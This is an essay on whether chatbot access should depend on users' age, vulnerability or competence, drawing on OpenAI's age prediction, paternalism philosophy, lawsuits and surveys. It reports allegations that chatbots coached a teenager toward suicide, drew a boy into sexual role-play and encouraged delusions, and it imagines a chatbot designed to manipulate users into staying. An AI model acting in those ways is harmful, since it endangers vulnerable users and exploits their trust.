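# Should access to general-purpose chatbots depend on the user's vulnerability or competence?

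## What it means to make chatbot access conditional

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions on almost any subject. At first, nearly everyone with an account got the same service. Companies and legislatures increasingly set access conditions, which are facts about a user that must hold before a product, a feature or a kind of answer becomes available. Most of these conditions concern age, some concern signs of distress, and a few concern expertise or identity.

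ChatGPT is a familiar example of conditional access. Its maker, OpenAI, runs software that estimates from an account's behaviour whether the owner is under 18. The estimate can change over time and can override the date of birth given at sign-up. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, if the software starts classifying an adult as a minor, the adult gets an email and is moved to a version called ChatGPT for Teens. The account still works, but ChatGPT may limit gore, extreme dieting, dangerous stunts and romantic role-play. To get the adult version back, the owner submits a live selfie or a photo of an ID to Persona, an outside verification firm. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction.

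Many adults have been wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen version. After the January 2026 rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described paying subscribers stuck there, one of whom promised to cancel and delete the account rather than send a selfie. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* ranks teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom where they conflict, and 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes the company's view that ID checks are "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff".

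Should a chatbot do less for people who are easily harmed, or who lack the skill to use it well, if someone must first identify those people and will sometimes get it wrong?

### Ground, thing withheld, decider

Any rule that makes chatbot access conditional has to specify the basis for sorting users, what is withheld from some of them, and who decides. These three choices can vary independently, and people who seem to disagree about "age limits for chatbots" often have different combinations in mind.

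In the selfie case, access depends on age, but the reasons for using age concern vulnerability. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) cites teenagers' differences in risk perception, impulse control, peer influence and emotional regulation. Conditions based on competence are much rarer. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the teen version, quotes the head of CodeAI, an education group, who wants every student to understand how AI works, to spot its errors and to "know when to stop trusting it". These abilities would be a reasonable starting point for a competence standard, but OpenAI does not test anyone for them before opening an account.

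Access can also depend on a user's identity. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of Claude, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to a news item by Keegan that appears beside *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*.

A rule can withhold chatbots entirely or only certain features, kinds of answer or models. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. In September 2025 she asked US senators for age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots altogether, according to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill, targets features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and push notifications. OpenAI's teen version mostly withholds certain kinds of answer, and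 the order to Anthropic withheld particular models but not the company's others.

Tiered access, which gives different classes of user different features, answers or models, can add things as well as remove them. When a teenager asks ChatGPT to do an assignment, it may steer them into Study Mode, which works through the problem with guiding questions. OpenAI also shows no ads in teen accounts, so an adult placed in the teen tier by mistake loses access to violent role-play but also sees no ads.

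Whether people accept a restriction on a chatbot can depend on who chooses it. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a filter that makes answers more cautious about violence, sexual role-play, body shaming and similar topics. OpenAI switches it on for teen accounts, and the teenager cannot switch it off, though a parent with a linked account may be able to. In a school or company workspace, the administrator can set it for everyone. An adult with an ordinary account can turn it on or off. The filter works the same way in each case, but hardly anyone would object to an adult choosing it, while many adults object strongly when OpenAI chooses it for them.

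Legislatures and device makers can also decide who gets access. The GUARD Act, another US federal bill, would require companies to put users through a "reasonable age verification process", as quoted by Transformer. Apple relies on the birth date entered when someone sets up a device, and expects a parent to take part. Google uses data it already has. Both companies then tell an app that the user is old enough without sharing the exact birth date.

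Often one party sets the condition and another has to apply it. If the second party can't check the condition in time, the result is a ban on everyone. The order to Anthropic arrived on a Friday night and covered some of the company's own staff. Anthropic turned both models off for everybody, presumably because it had no quick way to tell its users' nationalities. Its Fable models have since returned to public release.

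### Vulnerability, competence and capacity

A person is vulnerable if their condition or circumstances make them more likely to be harmed by a product, or to be harmed badly. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), similarly defines a vulnerable customer in its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum, and anyone can become more or less vulnerable. Poor health, life events such as new caring duties, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as poor literacy or numeracy, all make people more vulnerable.

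Low capability differs from the other kinds of vulnerability on that list because it is close to what most people would call a lack of competence. Competence, which a driving test examines, is the knowledge and skill needed to use a product without serious harm to oneself or others. A bank regulator can group vulnerability and incompetence together, since its remedy for both is better treatment by the bank. Rules on chatbot access need to separate them, because teaching can remedy incompetence but not a vulnerability such as grief.

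Lawyers and doctors also use "competence" to mean the mental ability to make one's own decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* warns that disputes over whether this differs from "capacity" can be very confusing, and that the law outside medicine sometimes judges a person's abilities as a whole. "Decision-making capacity" is the safer term for the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision.

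The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, defines lack of capacity precisely. A person lacks capacity in a matter only if, at the time, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate the decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. People are presumed to have capacity unless someone shows, on the balance of probabilities, that they lack it. A person's age, appearance or condition is not enough by itself to show this, and neither is a choice that looks unwise.

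Philosophers often divide competence a little differently, into understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Appreciation, which roughly means grasping that the facts apply to oneself, matters a good deal with chatbots, because someone can correctly state that a chatbot is software and still believe that the one they talk to is in love with them.

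An ordinary person can be both competent and vulnerable. OpenAI's announcement of the teen version of ChatGPT features Crystal Yang, a teenager in Texas who used ChatGPT to help build a platform of audio games for blind students, which has grown to 50 games and 200,000 users. A 15-year-old with skills like that is more competent with the tool than most adults, but those skills do little to help the same 15-year-old at one in the morning, convinced that everybody at school hates them.

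A person may be neither competent nor especially vulnerable. Suppose a healthy man of 45 with savings and a family has never learned that chatbots make things up, and he trusts one about the deadline for appealing a parking fine. He lacks competence, but he is not especially vulnerable, because he will lose only a small sum and recover from the loss.

Mental capacity is distinct from both vulnerability and skill at using a chatbot. A recent widow who talks to a chatbot until three every morning may be at real risk yet understand what she is doing. Under the English legal test, an unwise habit does not by itself mean she lacks capacity. A programmer in a manic episode may lack the capacity to decide whether to empty a savings account but still be highly skilled at using a chatbot.

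An account label cannot easily capture distinctions like these. Age changes slowly and in one direction, but vulnerability comes and goes with events, and a person's capacity can differ between two decisions made on the same afternoon.

### Why older access rules fit badly

Most current rules on who may see what online assume that a service has an existing body of content. More than 20 US states require age checks on websites where a substantial portion of the material, typically a third or more, is pornographic, according to Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025). Britain's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks from services that publish or allow pornography, whatever share of their content it makes up, and the regulator, Ofcom, can require the checks for specific parts of a service.

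Both designs work, in principle, because somebody can classify the contents of a website's library. A chatbot instead generates each answer on request, and the same question can produce different answers on different days. A one-third threshold requires a known total, which nobody can give for ChatGPT, and a chatbot has no adult section to put behind a gate. Ofcom has confirmed that the British act covers generative AI, but conceded that, as of September 2025, it had not settled how to turn the duties into workable rules for such products.

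Older rules also assume that a restricted place serves mainly one purpose. At the hearing where Garcia testified, Senator Marsha Blackburn compared chatbots and the rest of the online world with liquor stores and strip clubs, where the law keeps children out. A child turned away from a liquor store loses nothing else by it. A general-purpose chatbot may help the same child with algebra at four o'clock, explain an eviction letter to the family at six, and hear at midnight what the child has told nobody else. Shut the door and all three go. (Transformer adds that a bouncer who checks an ID forgets it, which computer systems need not do.)

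Even within one subject, the wording of a request may not reveal whether answering it is safe. A question about how much of a common painkiller is dangerous could come from a nursing student, a parent whose toddler has found the packet, or someone who wrote an hour earlier that they wanted to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary alone can mean something else after earlier signs of distress, which may be in a separate conversation. The company therefore has ChatGPT keep short "safety summaries" of such signs for a limited time. A reviewer who classified each item separately, as one would with a website, would miss the danger.

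Tech Policy Press considered three ways lawmakers could adapt: separate products for separate age groups, one product with a filter tied to verified age, or duties on companies to test their models and show how they reduce foreseeable harms. It warned that teenagers may abandon a product they think is inferior, that filters let some content through when outputs are probabilistic, and that general duties are vague and hard to enforce. It expected a hybrid, which is roughly what has emerged. ChatGPT for Teens has its own name and study tools, but it is the same underlying chatbot with stricter settings.

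### False positives, false negatives and base rates

Any condition that doesn't rely on the user's own word requires a test, and tests can be wrong in two ways. They can flag someone who isn't in the restricted group (a false positive), like the adult asked for a selfie, or miss someone who is (a false negative).

*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) gives an example of the second kind of error. A tester working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and talked about cutting herself for 15 minutes, but the parent got no alert. Other conversations about self-harm or a hidden eating disorder ran for as long as an hour, also without an alert. Because these conversations were staged, they show that misses happen but can't be used to estimate how often they happen among real teenagers.

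People also find it hard to tell from a conversation whether a user is a minor. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026), 50 adults without special training judged this for 40 deliberately difficult dialogues. They were right 72.6 percent of the time overall and 54.8 percent of the time on borderline cases, which is not much better than chance.

How much damage errors do depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all users who have the trait in question. The table applies one hypothetical test to two groups of very different size. The test misses 12 percent of the people it is meant to identify. OpenAI's age software at times mistook minors for adults at that rate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026. The other error rate, wrongly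 flagging 5 percent of everyone else, is an assumption, as is the figure of 100 minors in every 1,000 users. The base rate for suicidal planning is from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of it.

| Of 1,000 users | Looking for minors | Looking for suicidal planning or intent |
|---|---|---|
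| In the group (base rate) | 100 | 1.5 |
| Rightly flagged | 88 | 1.3 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 12 | 0.2 |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives) | 45 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 66% | about 3% |

The test has the same error rates in both columns, but two in three of its flags for age are correct, compared with about one in forty for suicidal planning. If the false-positive rate fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, nine in ten age flags would be correct, but nearly nine in ten flags for suicidal planning would still be wrong. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a smaller share than for suicidal planning.

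A small error rate can also affect many people. The Decoder puts ChatGPT's under-18 users at about 100 million a week, so misclassifying 12 percent of them as adults would give about 12 million minors the adult version.

A provider can reduce one kind of error by moving the cut-off, but this increases the other kind. OpenAI has said that it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of someone's age, which catches more minors but also sends more adults to Persona. Whether a given cut-off is reasonable depends on what the provider does when it flags someone. Adding a helpline number to an answer takes almost nothing from the 50 people who didn't need one, whereas locking their accounts takes away a tool they use for work, study and company so that the provider can reach one or two people who need help.

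## When it is right to restrict people for their own good

Locking fifty accounts to reach one or two people in danger sounds like a bad bargain. Whether it is one depends partly on facts about chatbots and partly on a much older question, which is when anyone may override another person's choice for that person's own good. The usual case for restricting chatbot users has five premises:

1. Some users face serious harm from a chatbot.
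2. Those users cannot adequately protect themselves.
3. Companies or regulators can identify them well enough.
4. Restricting them reduces the harm.
5. The benefits lost and the burdens imposed are smaller than the harm prevented.

The premises about serious harm, identification and the effect of a restriction (1, 3 and 4) are mainly empirical. Researchers can find out how many teenagers a chatbot hurts, how often age checks are wrong, and whether users who lose one chatbot switch to another. The other two premises also involve moral judgments. Psychologists can measure how well a 14-year-old resists flattery, but how much resistance is "adequate" is partly a moral question. Comparing benefits with harms also requires weighing privacy, dignity and the risk of death against one another.

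Even if all five are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A gentler measure, such as a warning, might prevent the same harm. The argument also assumes that a person's own good can justify restricting them, which many philosophers deny when the person is a competent adult.

### Mill's adults and children

The best-known case against restricting people for their own good comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may coerce someone, whether by law or by public opinion, only to prevent harm to others, which philosophers call the harm principle. In Mill's view, a man's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for forcing him. Other people may reason or plead with him, but they must leave the decision to him.

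Mill meant his principle only for people "in the maturity of their faculties". He excluded children and young people below the legal age of adulthood, because they still need others to protect them from their own actions. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this distinction as one about the burden of proof. Anyone who interferes with an adult of sound mind has to justify doing so, while in a child's case the burden falls on whoever objects to the interference.

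Mill also excluded "backward" societies, and thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern them as long as it improved them. Hardly anyone would defend that now. His example is a good reason to be careful with exceptions for immaturity, since those who decide who counts as immature are rarely covered by the exception themselves.

A later chapter of *On Liberty* gives an example that philosophers still debate. If someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if falling is only a risk, the passer-by should only warn them, unless the person is a child, is delirious, or is in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents reflection. That last condition could well describe an adult who has spent six hours talking to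 a chatbot about a supposed conspiracy that no one else has noticed.

Mill's argument about selling poisons applies readily to chatbots. He approved of compulsory warning labels, since no buyer can want to be unaware that a substance is dangerous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. By the same reasoning, it would be acceptable to require a notice that a chatbot is software and makes mistakes, but not to require a therapist's letter before anyone may talk to it about their feelings.

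### Dworkin's definition of paternalism

Dworkin calls an act paternalistic when it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, the actor does it without that person's consent, and the actor does it only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote the person's interests, values or good. This definition is narrower than common usage, since people often call any protective rule paternalistic.

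Several chatbot restrictions fail one of these conditions. An adult who switches on a filter for their own account has consented to it. A company that limits teenagers' accounts purely for fear of lawsuits isn't acting for the teenagers' good. And the US government presumably didn't suspend foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models for the foreigners' own benefit. Objections to paternalism don't apply to these measures, which must be judged on other grounds.

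The condition about interfering with liberty is the hardest to apply. Dworkin imagines a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father took away. A company that never offered romantic role-play is in much the same position as the father. A law that forbids every company to offer it interferes with liberty more clearly, because customers can't go elsewhere.

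Dworkin also separates pure paternalism, which restricts only the people it protects, from impure paternalism, which restricts a larger group. Age checks on chatbots are impure paternalism because adults mistaken for minors have to send a selfie and get no protection in return. Their own good can't justify the selfie, so a defender has to argue that adults owe children this much cooperation. That may be true, but it is a claim about fairness between people, which is easy to miss in premise 5 because it adds everyone's gains and losses into one total.

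### Feinberg on voluntary choices

In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg drew a general rule from Mill's bridge example. The state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when it must step in briefly to find out whether the conduct is voluntary. This is soft paternalism. Hard paternalism also protects competent adults from the consequences "even of their fully voluntary choices", according to a later definition by Feinberg, quoted in Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*.

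Feinberg considers a choice fully voluntary if the person knows the relevant facts and nobody is coercing them. Compulsion, misinformation, excitement, clouded judgement and immature reasoning make it less voluntary. Most choices are somewhere between fully voluntary and involuntary.

Feinberg tested the rule on a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly believes the drug is harmless, the state may refuse it, because the patient isn't choosing to take something harmful. If the patient wants the drug because it is harmful, the request is so odd that the state may presume something is wrong, though the patient can try to show otherwise. The case is harder when the patient accepts the risk because he thinks the pleasure is worth it. If the drug gives an hour's mild euphoria followed by a painful death, Feinberg would still presume that the choice isn't voluntary.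 If the drug is more like tobacco, the state may tax it, regulate it and keep urging people not to use it. But a ban would have an "acrid moral flavor", because it replaces the person's informed judgement of what is worthwhile with the state's.

Arneson explains that Feinberg later required a choice to be "voluntary enough", a standard that rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm. An impulsive decision to chat until two in the morning would easily meet it, but an equally impulsive decision to stop taking heart medication on a chatbot's suggestion might not.

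Arneson rejects the ban on hard paternalism altogether. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every important choice both override people's judgement about their own good, but the seat-belt law barely touches their control over their lives. Arneson thinks it is "fanaticism" to insist on the right against interference when the interference is that slight and the good at stake is enormous. This is persuasive for seat belts, because almost everyone agrees that a crash is bad and a belt takes a second to fasten. The argument would also support a chatbot that suggests a break after three hours. It gives much weaker support for taking away a product that a competent adult values and uses every day, because that interference isn't slight.

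### Goodin's duty to protect

Mill and Feinberg asked when others may interfere, while Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable*, focused more on what others must do. People usually think their special duties to family, friends or clients come from commitments they have made. Goodin's *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985) argues that these duties come from the other person's vulnerability, so we owe something to many people to whom we have promised nothing.

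*Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) describes the idea that the more one person can affect another's interests, the greater their responsibility to protect those interests. A chatbot company can't escape that responsibility by pointing to its terms of service. Someone who depends on a chatbot for advice they can't get elsewhere is vulnerable to the company that decides how it answers, even if they accepted those terms.

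Goodin held that what we owe vulnerable people doesn't depend on how they became vulnerable. Rogers and colleagues disagree, and chatbots give us good reason to agree with them. A company seems to owe more to a user who became dependent because of its design choices than to one who happened to use its product while distressed.

Another objection comes from Panitch and Horne, who argue in *Vulnerability, Health Care, and Need* that vulnerability matters only indirectly, because the harm a person risks is what creates the duty. Anyone who wants to restrict "vulnerable users" should therefore name the harm. A teenager with an eating disorder and a pensioner who believes every investment tip are both vulnerable, but a single "vulnerable" setting would probably serve neither well.

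Goodin's principle also doesn't require protecting people by restricting them. Rogers and colleagues think it could lead to unwarranted paternalism because it aims at protection and neglects people's ability to run their own lives. They want help for vulnerable people to support that ability wherever possible. A company might therefore meet its duty by giving better answers or helping a user reach a person, without restricting the user's access.

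### Insult, lost help and conflicted guardians

Restricting a whole group can insult its competent members. Mill objected to limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation because the limit inconveniences everyone when only some people drink too much, and because it treats the labouring classes as "children or savages". Rogers and colleagues find a similar problem in medical research. The Belmont Report, an influential American statement of research ethics from 1979, listed racial minorities, the poor, the very sick and people in institutions as vulnerable groups. Such labels can stereotype everyone in a group as unable to decide for themselves.

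A decent defence of age limits is that they treat people much the same over a lifetime, since everybody starts out as a minor and almost everybody stops being one. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Apps Need a Higher Minimum Age*, an essay about children under 13, concedes that any particular age is arbitrary but argues that the line can still follow a real difference between the people on either side. That argument is convincing at 12 and much less so at 17. The point about lifetimes mostly fails for restrictions based on a psychiatric diagnosis, since many people have theirs for life, and such a restriction would single out a minority that is already often treated with condescension.

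A more practical objection is that restriction removes help from those who need it most. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect*, from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues that a ban would cut young people off from round-the-clock support. It cites a survey in which 72 percent of young people had tried an AI companion, many of them for advice, social practice or emotional support. But the survey measures use, which doesn't show that the companions help. ITIF is also defending "safe AI companions", and much of the dispute is about whether the products are safe.

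When a chatbot turns people away, those without a good doctor or close friends lose the most. Rogers and colleagues call it "pathogenic vulnerability" when, for example, a policy meant to protect people leaves them more vulnerable. Medical researchers kept children, pregnant women and people with mental illnesses out of studies to protect them, which left doctors knowing too little about how to treat them. A company that shut out everyone with a history of psychosis might likewise never learn how its chatbot could talk to them safely.

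One reply is to restrict only the harmful uses. A company can stop its chatbot from playing a teenager's girlfriend and still let it help with algebra. But restricting whole topics can also do harm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that a ban on discussing self-harm or eating disorders could stop a chatbot from directing someone to help. Its other example is a question about daily calories. As with the question about painkillers, whether an answer helps or harms depends on who is asking. So the company would have to distinguish between kinds of answer, which is harder than blocking a list of subjects.

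A company that earns more when people stay longer has a conflict of interest when it decides whether to restrict them for their own good. The Algorithmic Bridge makes this point about firms competing for young users, since none can expect to win by being the least engaging. Mill saw the same conflict in the drinks trade. He thought that dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness "is a real evil", and that it justified restrictions on dealers that would otherwise infringe liberty.

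Goodin preferred public institutions for a related reason. As Panitch and Horne explain, a public agency has to help everyone who meets its rule, whereas a private helper can refuse arbitrarily, which makes the dependent person even more dependent. But governments make poor guardians too. Feinberg thought that a power to overrule informed choices created serious risks of tyranny. A regulator also isn't present when someone types something alarming, whereas the company's software is. The most plausible arrangement is for public bodies to write the rules, companies to apply them, and outsiders to check the results. This limits the company's conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the company still decides how hard to look for vulnerable users.

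### Manipulation and soft paternalism

Supporters of restriction can also use the profit motive to answer Mill and Feinberg on their own terms. Suppose a chatbot sends pleading messages whenever users try to leave, because its maker has found that these messages get people to stay. A user who stays for that reason hasn't chosen entirely freely. The less voluntary the choice, the easier it is to defend interference as soft paternalism, even when the user is an adult.

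It is hard to decide what counts as manipulation. Dworkin calls the concept amorphous and describes experiments in which people's views on whether a nudge was manipulative depended on whether it served their own politics. Someone who already dislikes companion chatbots will easily judge them manipulative.

Dworkin's discussion of nudges suggests a more useful test, under which an influence limits a person's autonomy if, once aware of it, they would reject it and it would stop affecting their choices. A company could try this by telling users that it designs its goodbye messages to keep them talking, then counting how many turn the messages off. The test would miss a user who recognizes the tactic, hates it and stays anyway. Feinberg's account covers that user, because compulsion makes a choice less voluntary whether or not the person notices it.

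Even when this argument works, it mostly supports restricting the product rather than the user. If begging makes the choice less free, the company can stop the begging and let the user keep the chatbot. Shutting out the user makes sense only if the company can't or won't remove the manipulation, or if the user has already lost the ability to stop using the chatbot.

### Rules about people and rules about decisions

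A status-based rule applies to everyone with a certain characteristic, such as being under 18, whatever decision they are making. A decision-specific rule requires someone to assess a particular person making a particular choice, as English mental capacity law does.

Feinberg described how a careful decision-specific procedure might work. A policeman sees a man about to chop off his own hand and stops him by force, since hardly anyone would choose that voluntarily. The man can then go before a tribunal, which looks for evidence that he is calm, competent and free. It judges only "whether the choice really is his", not whether the plan is wise. The stranger or more dangerous the choice, the stricter the standard of evidence should be.

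Assessing each person's competence is fairer than setting an age limit, because a thoughtful 16-year-old could pass and a badly confused 40-year-old could fail. But a single ten-minute assessment for each of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would take nearly 17 million hours, or about 9,000 people working full-time for a year. The assessors would also need to know what each teenager wanted to ask and why, which teenagers often want to keep private. An age check requires only the person's age, and families can know the rule in advance.

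Choosing status-based rules because they are workable means accepting that they will treat some individuals wrongly. That is easier to accept when the restriction is small and temporary, and much harder when it takes away something important or when the person has no way to show that it shouldn't apply to them. A sensible compromise is to set the default by age and look more closely when the stakes are high. OpenAI already does something like this by giving teenagers stricter settings and monitoring conversations for signs of distress, although its software falls far short of Feinberg's tribunal.

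### An adult who prefers a chatbot

Suppose a divorced lorry driver of 52 talks to a chatbot most evenings. He knows that it is software and that its maker could change it tomorrow. He has tried a bowling club and two dating apps, and he prefers the chatbot.

He may well be harming himself, since years of evenings like this could leave him with nobody to call when he is ill. But premise 2, that he can't adequately protect himself, looks false. He understands the risk and has decided to take it, much like Feinberg's patient who thinks the pleasure is worth the risk. For Feinberg, whether a risk is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, how likely and how valuable the benefit is, and whether there is a safer way to get that benefit. Outsiders can help him assess most of these, but only he can judge how much those evenings are worth to him.

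A soft paternalist can't justify restricting a man's use of a chatbot on the ground that he might regret it at 70. Arneson, who has no objection to hard paternalism, points out that young smokers may know that older smokers tend to wish they had never started, and their choice can still be voluntary. The case for interfering is stronger when a choice would destroy the person's ability to make choices later, which Dworkin mentions as a reason for banning mind-destroying drugs, but dull evenings with a chatbot are far less damaging than that.

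It would be right to restrict him if he came to believe that the chatbot loved him, or if he kept trying to stop and couldn't. Until then, the company may remind him that he is talking to a chatbot and suggest that he ring his sister. It shouldn't lock him out, which wouldn't give him any friends either.

### A teenager who asks about abuse at home

A 15-year-old girl tells a chatbot that her stepfather hits her, and asks whether that counts as abuse and what would happen if she told a teacher. She falls within Mill's exception for minors, so others may sometimes decide things for her. She also can't adequately protect herself.

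Yet the argument for restriction fails here, because the harm comes from her stepfather. Keeping her away from the chatbot does nothing to stop him, and it may take away the first place where she has dared to ask. On Goodin's account, the company now has a duty to answer her well, because she depends on it for information she may feel unable to get from anyone else. That means telling her plainly that this is abuse, explaining how to reach a helpline or an adult she trusts, and telling her to call the emergency services if she is in immediate danger.

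Her case also shows a problem with leaving these decisions to parents. The Cato Institute generally wants parents to set the limits, but notes that young people may ask chatbots things they aren't yet comfortable asking their parents. The CHAT Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would have barred minors from AI companions unless a parent or guardian registered the account, and according to ITIF its wording also covered ChatGPT. For this girl, the guardian who controls the account might be the man she is asking about, and an automatic alert to him could put her in more danger.

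The company can still refuse to engage the same girl in romantic role-play, because the chatbot itself would cause the harm and she would lose very little without the role-play.

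## Age as a stand-in for vulnerability

A company that knows only that a girl is 15 doesn't know whether her stepfather hits her, whether she has friends, or whether she has thought about suicide. An age limit can still make sense if people below it are much more likely than everyone else to come to harm, because the company can then use age in place of the facts it can't see. Lawmakers began to act, largely in response to the deaths of two boys, before researchers had much data on how much more likely young people are to be harmed.

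### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, Megan Garcia's son, died in Florida in February 2024. That October, Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in federal court. She alleged that a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* had drawn her son into a romantic and sexual relationship, and that this led to his death. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy, so the ruling didn't establish any of them. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, and no court has decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

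The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user from Orange County, California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability (Watwe, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son to kill himself. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it.

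The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still give a dangerous answer another time. If Raine did have a long history of suicidal thoughts, that would weaken the claim that ChatGPT was the sole cause, but it would also make him one of the people a badly designed chatbot could most easily hurt. His history would then have put him at far more risk than his age did, since most 16-year-olds don't have one like it.

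The Raine case is still open. In January 2026 a judge coordinated it with about a dozen similar suits so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families were still fighting the case at the start of December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) told the story of another boy, Mathias Habib, who was 15 and lived in Lebanon.

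Habib's family is among many new plaintiffs. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 complaints over two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading parents about safety, citing the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. But their examples of harm also include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and poor tax advice, which are not mainly childhood problems. The coordinated California cases also cover the murder-suicide committed by Stein-Erik Soelberg, who was 56.

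Lawsuits like these can show how a chatbot might contribute to a death. But they are a poor guide to how much age matters, because the cases that reach a court or a Senate hearing aren't a random sample. A 14-year-old usually has parents who will read the chat logs and hire a lawyer, while an isolated man of 50 may have nobody who knows he used a chatbot.

### What teenagers use chatbots for

Surveys cover far more young people than lawsuits do, though their results vary considerably with the question asked. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which it ran with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82 percent had used AI to look things up, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had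 used it as a companion. Many respondents were adults, so the figures don't describe minors specifically.

The Digital Wellness Lab's own survey, *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), covered only minors. In late 2025, the lab questioned about 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. All of them had already used a chatbot, so the results overstate use among teenagers in general. At least two-thirds in each country often used chatbots to search for answers. Only 30 percent in the United States, 34 percent in Brazil and 13 percent in France often used them to socialize.

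Common Sense Media got a much higher number in 2025, when it surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. It found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion, the figure ITIF uses to argue against bans, and about half of those surveyed used one at least a few times a month. "Ever tried" is a much looser test than "often", since it includes teenagers who used a companion only once. YouthLink Scotland's *Generation Isolation 2025* (2025) reports that 39 percent of young people had turned to a chatbot for advice, company or support, though only 6 percent trusted AI more than a real person.

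Teenagers of the same age also use chatbots quite differently, so age alone can't distinguish one who role-plays every night from one who occasionally checks a date for a history essay. Among Americans in the Digital Wellness Lab survey, 40 percent of boys often used chatbots for role-play, compared with 23 percent of girls, and 46 percent of boys saw a chatbot as a potential friend, compared with 33 percent of girls. Brazilian teenagers were more than twice as likely as French ones to use a chatbot daily.

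### Evidence of harm and benefit

Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness in the Gallup survey. The chatbot may have made them lonelier, lonely people may have sought it out, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may have caused both. A survey taken at one time can rarely separate such explanations, and Gallup's researchers say that their data can't.

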